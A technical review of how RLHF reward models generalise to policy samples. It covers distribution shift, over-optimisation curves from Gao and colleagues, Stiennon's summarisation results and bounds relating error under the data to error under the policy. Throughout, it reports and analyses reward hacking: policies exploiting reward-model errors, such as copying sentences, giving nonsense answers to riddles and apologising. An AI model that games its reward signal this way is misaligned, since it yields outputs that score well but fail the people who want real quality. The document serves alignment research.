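# Reward Model Generalisation to Policy Samples in RLHF, and the Case for Training on Preferences Directly

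## How a language model is trained from human comparisons, and the two approximations involved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those marks to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, and Google and Anthropic have used it for Gemini and Claude. The method is practical because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one or scoring each consistently.

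The reward model learns from answers that people have compared, but then has to score new answers that nobody has compared, because the language model's answers change as it trains. RLHF works only to the extent that these scores are accurate. Much of the research on preference training is about when they are, and whether training the language model directly on the comparisons avoids the problem.

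### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A language model takes a text prompt, x, and produces a text response, y. It generates the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible responses for every prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, written π(y | x), and its actions are complete responses.

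*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three stages. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from OpenAI's models to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy, which is the model being trained, answered each prompt, and the reward model scored the answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small, then shifted the policy towards higher scores. A response that the current version of the policy writes during this stage is called an on-policy sample.

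The model from the first stage is also the reference policy, π_ref. Training starts from it, and a penalty keeps the trained policy close to it.

A single comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred ("winning") response y_w and a rejected ("losing") response y_l. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset with answers from 21 language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The label alone doesn't show whether the annotator preferred it for the correct name or for the advice.

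The symbol μ denotes the distribution that produced the responses in the comparisons. In textbook accounts, the reference policy generates both responses, so μ = π_ref. In practice, μ can be a mixture. For InstructGPT, most comparisons used responses from supervised models, and some used responses from models already trained with PPO.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | Prompt and response |
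| y_w, y_l | Preferred and rejected response in a comparison |
| ρ | Distribution of prompts |
| μ | Data distribution: the source of the responses in the comparisons |
| π | Policy: the language model in training |
| π_ref | Reference policy: the model from which training starts |
| r(x, y) | Score, or reward, of response y to prompt x |
| β | Strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref |

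### From comparisons to a score

To get from "this one is better" to a number, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It gives every response a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y ≻ y′ means that a person prefers y to y′, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so a single score means nothing by itself, and adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes none of them.

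The reward model is usually a language model whose final output layer developers have replaced with a linear layer that returns one number. Training adjusts it to minimise the logistic loss over the set D of collected comparisons:

L(r) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l) ∼ D} [ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores higher. If training changes only the linear layer, it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' internal representations.

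### Training the policy on the score

The policy then trains to earn a high average score without moving far from π_ref:

J(π) = E_{x ∼ ρ, y ∼ π} [ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty keeps the responses varied and stops the policy from moving too far from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason implies that the reward model is accurate only near that distribution.

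This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by β leaves the average, over the policy's responses, of r/β − log(π/π_ref). The definition of π⋆ allows r/β to be rewritten as log(π⋆/π_ref) + log Z. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

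J(π)/β = log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The term log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore maximised only at π = π⋆. Developers cannot compute Z(x) for a real language model because it is a sum over every possible text, so they approach the optimum by sampling responses and updating the policy.

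Early systems usually used PPO. Many newer pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and training raises the probability of those that score above the rest of the group. In mathematics or coding, a program can often check the response, so no learned score is necessary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses preference reward models as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no such check exists. Liu and colleagues treat checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a checker does not measure tone, helpfulness or safety. Both PPO and GRPO train the policy using only scores of on-policy samples.

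### The two approximations

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper that first circulated in 2023, identified two approximations on which this procedure depends. (They write τ for β.)

Developers make the first approximation when they fit the reward model, replacing preferences over pairs with one score per response. Scores impose a consistency that people's preferences may lack. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern. The Bradley-Terry formula requires more than the absence of such cycles, because it makes odds multiply. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, then A must beat C nine times in ten. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the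 formula fits a set of preferences if and only if the odds between any two compared responses equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. A designer of synthetic data can guarantee this by drawing the winners from one generator and the losers, independently, from another, but nothing guarantees it for the preferences of human annotators.

The second approximation comes in the next stage, when the policy trains on the scores. RLHF assumes that the reward model will generalise to what Azar and colleagues call "out-of-distribution data sampled by the policy". The loss L averages over responses from μ, while the objective J averages over responses from π. A badly wrong score on a response that μ almost never produces therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, but it can dominate the policy's training once π produces that response often. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) also place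 this assumption at the policy-training stage in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*.

More data from the same source need not close the gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's responses. Training finds the parameters that best predict human preferences over those responses. Other parameters may better predict preferences over a later policy's responses, and typically do after the first step of policy training. The argument assumes that no parameters reproduce human preferences exactly. If some did, unlimited data of this kind would lead to them, and the change of policy would do no harm.

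The two approximations are linked. Pukdee and colleagues show that when Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent the preferences, the fit gives the closest available scores, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The same human preferences can therefore yield different scores when sampled under a different μ. Even when the Bradley-Terry formula holds, their guarantee that the fit recovers the true preferences covers only the pairs compared in the data. Direct methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, keep the first approximation but were said to bypass the second.

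### What "out-of-distribution" means here

With language models, the term usually refers to responses that the data could have contained. A language model turns its scores into token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, every completion therefore has some positive probability under every such policy. If language models wrote the data, μ and π have the same support, meaning the set of responses with non-zero probability, but differ in how often they produce each response.

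A finite dataset may contain no example of a response that μ has a small probability of producing. If μ produces a kind of response once in a million draws, 50,000 comparisons will most likely not include it, and the reward model will have to extrapolate its score from other responses. Liu and colleagues write of outputs that are "rare or entirely absent" in the preference data. Coverage is the usual term for how well the collected data represent the responses a policy may produce.

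The formula for π⋆ shows how rare responses can become common. When β = 0.1, consider a response that is 10,000 times less likely than an alternative under π_ref but scores one point higher on the reward model. The optimum multiplies its relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000, making it roughly 2.2 times as likely as the alternative. The extra point may be an error that went largely uncorrected because the training data contained so few comparisons of such responses. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward, or moves the policy further from π_ref, while true quality falls.

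*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's distribution. The gap can change as optimisation gets stronger, because the policy may move towards responses less like the labelled ones. Length is a typical example, as a reward model may learn that longer answers tend to win, which is accurate enough for the answers in the data, and a policy can then learn to be verbose. Using a larger judge does not rule out this problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* notes that its own reference evaluator's agreement with labels on a fixed set of stories does not establish that its preferences are reliable on the responses that policies write later.

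### Response shift and prompt shift

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of shift that can occur between the comparisons and the policy's training. In prompt shift, the prompts change, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts has to score summaries of news articles. In response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different distribution, because another model wrote them or because the policy has since changed. The second approximation chiefly concerns response shift. Real pipelines can contain both. InstructGPT had some prompt shift because its reward model was trained partly on prompts written by contractors, while the PPO stage used only prompts from OpenAI's customers.

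*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured the two shifts separately. It took an open reward model and a set of human comparisons between English summaries, and machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Source text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy |
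|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the response shift removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance and the prompt shift about 9%. Translating the summaries also raised the model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 14.5% to 20.0%, while translating only the source texts lowered it to 10.8%. Translation is a crude stand-in for the effect of training on a policy, which would normally keep writing in English but change in style, length or content. The study also covers only one reward model and one task. These limits make it weaker evidence for how much damage to expect in RLHF than for the finding that response shift does more damage than prompt shift.

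### Comparisons written by other models

The response shift described so far develops during training, which starts with π = π_ref = μ. With much preference data, however, π_ref already differs from μ, so the shift exists before the first update. Collecting comparisons is expensive, so developers reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from models unrelated to the one being trained. The PRISM example, with one answer from Flan-T5-XXL and one from GPT-4, is of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes the same point about DPO on a fixed dataset, where the policies that generated the responses need not be the reference model.

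A common remedy is to bring the starting model closer to the data. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their reference policy on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) mentions the same step as a possible recommendation whenever the responses come from another model. This only partly corrects the mismatch, because fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone pulls π_ref towards those responses rather than towards μ as a whole, and later training moves π away again.

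## Early evidence that reward models fail on the policy's own samples, 2017 to 2022

The assumption first failed in video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip with the better behaviour. The researchers fitted a reward predictor (the counterpart of a reward model) to those choices and trained the agent on its predictions. Labelling, fitting and training ran at the same time, so the contractors kept receiving clips of the agent's recent behaviour.

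Christiano's team removed parts of their procedure one at a time to find out which mattered. When they collected every comparison at the start of training, the agents did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Human error cannot explain the result, because the labels in these tests came from the games' real scores. The team attributed it to the change in the situations an agent meets as it learns, which means that a predictor fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong presumably loses many points and wins few, so early clips would contain little evidence about winning. The researchers concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

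### Labels collected before or during training

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They warned that a reward model trained on the original model's samples would face "a large distributional shift" if the trained policy became very different from the original model. They therefore tested two ways of collecting labels. In offline collection, labellers compared only responses from the original model. In online collection, they also compared responses from the policy as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

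Two of the tasks were to continue a book passage, one in a positive style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles. Labellers then made new comparisons between the policies' outputs to show which they preferred.

| Task | Labels per policy | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
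| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, but its results give 64%.)

Online labels made no clear difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that these tasks needed very little data. They also adjusted β to hold the style policies at a KL divergence of 6 or 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), which limited how far the responses could shift.

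The advantage on summaries may be partly due to chance. On Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except as variation between training runs. On news articles, online collection also raised the average ROUGE score, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, from 25.6 to 28.7. The researchers warned that this gap might also be largely noise, and on Reddit posts the two scores were almost equal.

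Fresh labels also cannot correct a reward model for behaviour that the labellers themselves reward. The online policies became "smart copiers", as the researchers called them, copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The reward model had learned the labels well, but the labels did not match what the researchers wanted. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

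### Summaries optimised too far

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest early evidence from human readers. The OpenAI team trained models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. To find out how far they could optimise a policy before the reward model's scores became useless, they used PPO to train several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying β so that some policies moved much further than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

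Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased, the labellers' preference for them fell further below the reward model's prediction. Eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with the labellers' choices. The worst results came from much heavier optimisation than the team used in practice. One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies the team adopted.

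When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE, a fixed formula, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a learned reward model.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often the reward models agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries from the same source was better. The table compares agreement rates for summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model with those for summaries from the RLHF policy of the same size.

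| Agreement with a labeller | Supervised model's summaries | RLHF policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The larger reward model lost about seven points on the policy's own samples. Poor generalisation does not explain the whole drop, because agreement between labellers also fell, by about ten points. The policy's summaries were harder to rank, perhaps because two samples from it tended to be similar in quality. The labellers' figure for the RLHF summaries also has a wide margin of error, about six points. However, the training data for the final reward models already included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from earlier RLHF policies, and a reward model trained only on the supervised model's samples would probably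 have lost more.

Some of the remaining errors were simple. The larger reward model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. When people improved a summary by shortening it, that model scored the edited version higher at most 66% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Human labels were too expensive for anyone to trace the rise and fall of quality in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth.

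The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and expressed gold scores in standard deviations.

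They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy's scores determine which one to keep. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The conventional formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

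which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

One of the paper's examples uses a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to the right answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a muddled description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, so the researchers fitted their curves to averages over many prompts.

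### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They used the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With coefficients a and b, which differ between methods and between proxies, the curves are

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

In both formulas, the term in a raises the gold score and the term in b eventually lowers it. Over-optimisation is the part of the curve beyond the gold score's peak. The proxy score keeps rising there, roughly in proportion to d at large distances, so someone who saw only the proxy score would think training was still going well.

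Calculus gives the position of each peak. For best-of-n, the slope a − 2bd is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope a − b log d − b is zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold score there is b times d.

The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in plots, so this example uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.4. The reinforcement learning curve then peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.48, where the KL divergence is about 20 nats and the gold score is 0.4 × 4.48, or 1.79.

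| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

At 148 nats, the policy's gold score is no higher than when it started. The gold score returns to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times its value where the score peaks, whatever the coefficients are.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The support for the reinforcement learning curve is somewhat weaker. They checked that it extrapolated from small distances to larger ones, but they had chosen its form after trying several alternatives on the data. The curve also cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

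KL divergence does not give a fair comparison of the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to over-optimise. Best-of-n selects among responses that the starting policy already writes, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed that PPO moved further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same average reward, while labellers judged the quality to be similar. When Gao's team plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. According to a reply under *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a LessWrong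 post about the paper, the researchers used KL divergence mostly because earlier work had.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before quality fell. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep the coefficient a fixed across all sizes and let only b fall as the proxy grew. A small change in b has a large effect on the peak because b appears inside an exponential. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

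More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Above that, adding comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the amount of data to a and b. Training once on four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data left it unchanged. There was also weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstood optimisation equally well, whether size or data had produced that loss.

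A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Results from only two policy sizes are weak evidence about much larger models.

The result for the KL penalty is the most awkward for standard RLHF, which relies on the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In these experiments, a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. A policy trained with a penalty followed the same gold curve and settled at an earlier point on it, much as if training had been stopped early.

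Early stopping is still useful if training ends near the peak. In ordinary RLHF, however, developers have no gold curve, so they must find the peak by asking people to judge samples or by some other independent test. Gao's team cautioned that the finding might depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth in KL divergence, even when the explicit penalty is zero.

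### Noise or unfamiliar responses

A falling gold score does not follow from random error alone. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Selecting a response with a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. On average, the gold score rises by the fraction

Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

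of the rise in the proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The gain is disappointing, but the gold score never goes down.

Because the measured gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that another effect must be involved. They expected the main cause to be that the policy's samples shift away from the proxy's training distribution, which weakens the relation between proxy and gold scores. On this reading, the coefficient b mostly measures failure of the second approximation, and it declines smoothly with proxy size because larger proxies generalise better. They called this effect extremal Goodhart and the earlier one regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

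This explanation is still standard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), likewise describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. But the 2022 experiments did not isolate the cause. Testing it directly would have required retraining the proxies on the policy's later samples and checking whether the decline disappeared. Gao's team only calculated what their curve would imply if data were collected repeatedly in this way, and left the experiment to others.

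### What a gold model cannot show

The gold model is itself a reward model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons, so it makes mistakes too, including one on the riddle. The proxy's highest-scoring answer among 30,000 candidates was a definition of a pothole. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, more than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge". Gold scores count as the truth in this experiment, so the pothole definition counted as the better answer.

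The gold model's scores, like the proxies', may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the gold model's training responses, because none of those came from policies optimised against these proxies. If the gold model and the proxy share a bias, for instance towards long answers, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement where a person would see none. Shared errors are likely because the two models had the same GPT-3 architecture and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Such errors would make the curves overstate how much optimisation is safe. Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models among the reasons why their results might not carry over to real settings.

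The labels were also cleaner than human ones. The gold model's labels were always consistent, while two labellers in the summarisation study agreed only 60% to 71% of the time. The design also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what developers want, which Ziegler's team had run into with copied summaries, because the gold model's scores are themselves the target.

These limits affect the numbers more than the general shape. Stiennon et al. had already found the rise and fall with human judges, on a different task and with only a few policies. The synthetic experiment added enough measurements to fit a formula, but it could not establish where the peak lies for human judgement or how steep the decline after it is.

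### Later revisions of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits the win rates of policies trained without a reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, a question the 2022 paper had left open. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the highest average gold score.

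The peak rose slowly, in line with the square root of log M. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises that quantity by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in the square root of M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy are not enough to tell which of the two logarithmic forms is right. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root of log M over log M.

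The researchers derived the formula from a simple model of selection. Suppose that the quality of every possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and reveal nothing about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log N), so the gain grows with the square root of a logarithm. The distance that the policy may move sets a second limit, because a policy with a KL divergence of K can do about as well as choosing the best of e^K draws. Together the limits give

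gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the probability that a given response suits a given prompt. In this model, developers should let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The result also held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added enough noise to flip about a third of the labels. It held again when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

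The derivation assumes that the qualities of responses are independent. If so, comparing two responses gives no information about a third, and a reward model cannot generalise to new responses. Yet the test prompts in the experiment were new, so every gain there came from generalisation. The good fit makes the formula a useful summary of these measurements, but it does not confirm the reasoning behind it. Because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, the number of prompts also grew with the size of the dataset, from two to 1,000, and some of the improvement may have come from the wider range of prompts.

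Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, and their judge was again a learned model. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

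## Why accuracy on collected comparisons does not carry over to the policy's samples

A reward model can fit the collected comparisons as well as any model could and still make the policy worse. We can work out the whole effect by hand in an example with only three possible responses.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a, b and c. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. Annotators have compared only a and b, and they preferred a 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, r(a) − r(b) must equal ln 3, or about 1.10. Since only differences between scores matter, let r(b) = 0. Suppose also that c is a bad response with a true score of −1.

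The comparisons contain no information about c. Two reward models that give the same rewards to a and b, but have r(c) = −1 and r(c) = 3, therefore have the same loss, both in training and on held-out comparisons of a and b. The best policy, whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), is very different for the two models.

| Policy | a | b | c | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
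| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Trained with r(c) = −1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Trained with r(c) = 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.83 | −0.70 |

Training with the second reward model leaves the policy with a lower true reward than it had at the start, even though its learned reward rises from 1.37 to 2.64. The KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.56 nats, so a small divergence does not mean the policy is safe here. Raising β to 4 reduces the damage, giving an average true reward of −0.15, but no value of β brings the policy above the reference policy's 0.03. The learned scores rank c first although its true reward is the lowest, so any movement towards higher learned scores lowers the true reward.

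### How error under μ becomes error under π

Let e(y) be the learned score of a response minus its true score. The average error over the policy's responses can be rewritten as an average over the data distribution:

E_{y ∼ π} [ e(y) ] = E_{y ∼ μ} [ ( π(y) / μ(y) ) e(y) ]

Once the policy has changed, each error has a weight of π/μ. If the policy produces a response 80 times as often as μ did, an error on that response counts 80 times as much.

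The identity requires μ to give some probability to every response that π can produce, and in the example it does not. Suppose instead that μ produces c 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between a and b. Fifty comparisons contain 100 responses, and the chance that none of them is c is 37%, so a reward model could still overrate c by four points. Its average error under μ would be 0.04. But the trained policy produces c about 83 times as often as μ, so the reward model's average error on the policy's samples is 3.34.

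Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, turn this argument into a general bound. Write J for the KL-penalised objective. The penalty is the same whether J uses learned or true scores, so it cancels, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

| J_learned(π) − J_true(π) | ≤ √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ μ) ) × √( E_μ[ e² ] )

The χ² divergence is another measure of the distance between two distributions, and 1 + χ² is the average of (π/μ)² over responses from μ. The first factor therefore measures how far the policy has moved from the data, and the second is the reward model's root mean squared error on the data. In the modified example, the factors are 8.34 and 0.4, and their product is 3.34. This is very close to the true error because nearly all the error and nearly all the shift come from the same response.

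In the paper, both distributions cover prompts as well as responses, and the first factor is at most the product of one coefficient for prompt shift and another for response shift. This bound on reward shift is one of three terms in a larger result about how far a measured objective can be from the true one. The other two cover the random error from sampling a finite number of prompts and responses, and the bias from clipping extreme values in the KL penalty. Using more prompts and samples reduces the random error but does not reduce the reward shift term. Reducing that term requires a more accurate reward model or comparisons that better resemble the policy's responses.

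The assumptions are mild: μ can produce everything π can, the χ² divergence is finite, and the squared error on the data is bounded. But nobody can calculate the bound from ordinary preference data. It depends on the error in scores, and comparisons give only differences between scores, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

The bound is also very loose for real policies. The quantity 1 + χ² is never smaller than exp(KL), so the first factor is at least exp(KL/2). Stiennon's team adopted summarisation policies with KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats. If the starting policy had written all the comparisons, 14 nats would make the factor at least 1,000. Scores in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so the bound would be informative only if the root mean squared error were below 0.001. Labellers still preferred light optimisation. The bound depends on the right quantities, but it is too loose to guarantee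 the result of a training run.

### Low error without low regret

Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Fluri and co-authors (2025) for the result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

In the three-response example, if μ produces c with probability p and the reward model overrates c by four points, the mean squared error is 16p, which approaches zero as p shrinks. The scores stay the same, so the policy trained on them still produces c 83% of the time. Therefore, no threshold for the average error is low enough to be safe for every data distribution.

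If μ is fixed first, a low enough error does guarantee a good result. When μ gives each of the three responses a probability of at least 1%, the first factor in the bound is at most 10 for every policy, so a root mean squared error of 0.01 keeps the average error at or below 0.1. The same reasoning gives no useful guarantee for a language model, because its least likely responses have probabilities too close to zero.

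### Why optimisation seeks out overrated responses

Training towards high learned scores selects partly for quality and partly for error. Substituting r + e for the learned score in the formula for the best policy separates the two:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) exp( e(y)/β )

The first two factors give the policy that training on the true scores would produce. The last factor raises the probability of overrated responses, and lowers that of underrated ones, relative to correctly scored ones. In the example, overrating c by four points makes it e⁴ (about 55) times as likely, relative to a and b, as it should be.

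Even if the reward model's errors averaged zero under the policy that the true scores would produce, they would average more than zero under the policy that the model's own scores produce. Liu and colleagues make the same point about choosing the single highest-scoring response. The error that matters is the one on the chosen response, and it can be large even when the average error is small.

A response that the reward model overrates can be ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Language models can easily produce apologies, so a policy can quickly find and exploit this kind of error.

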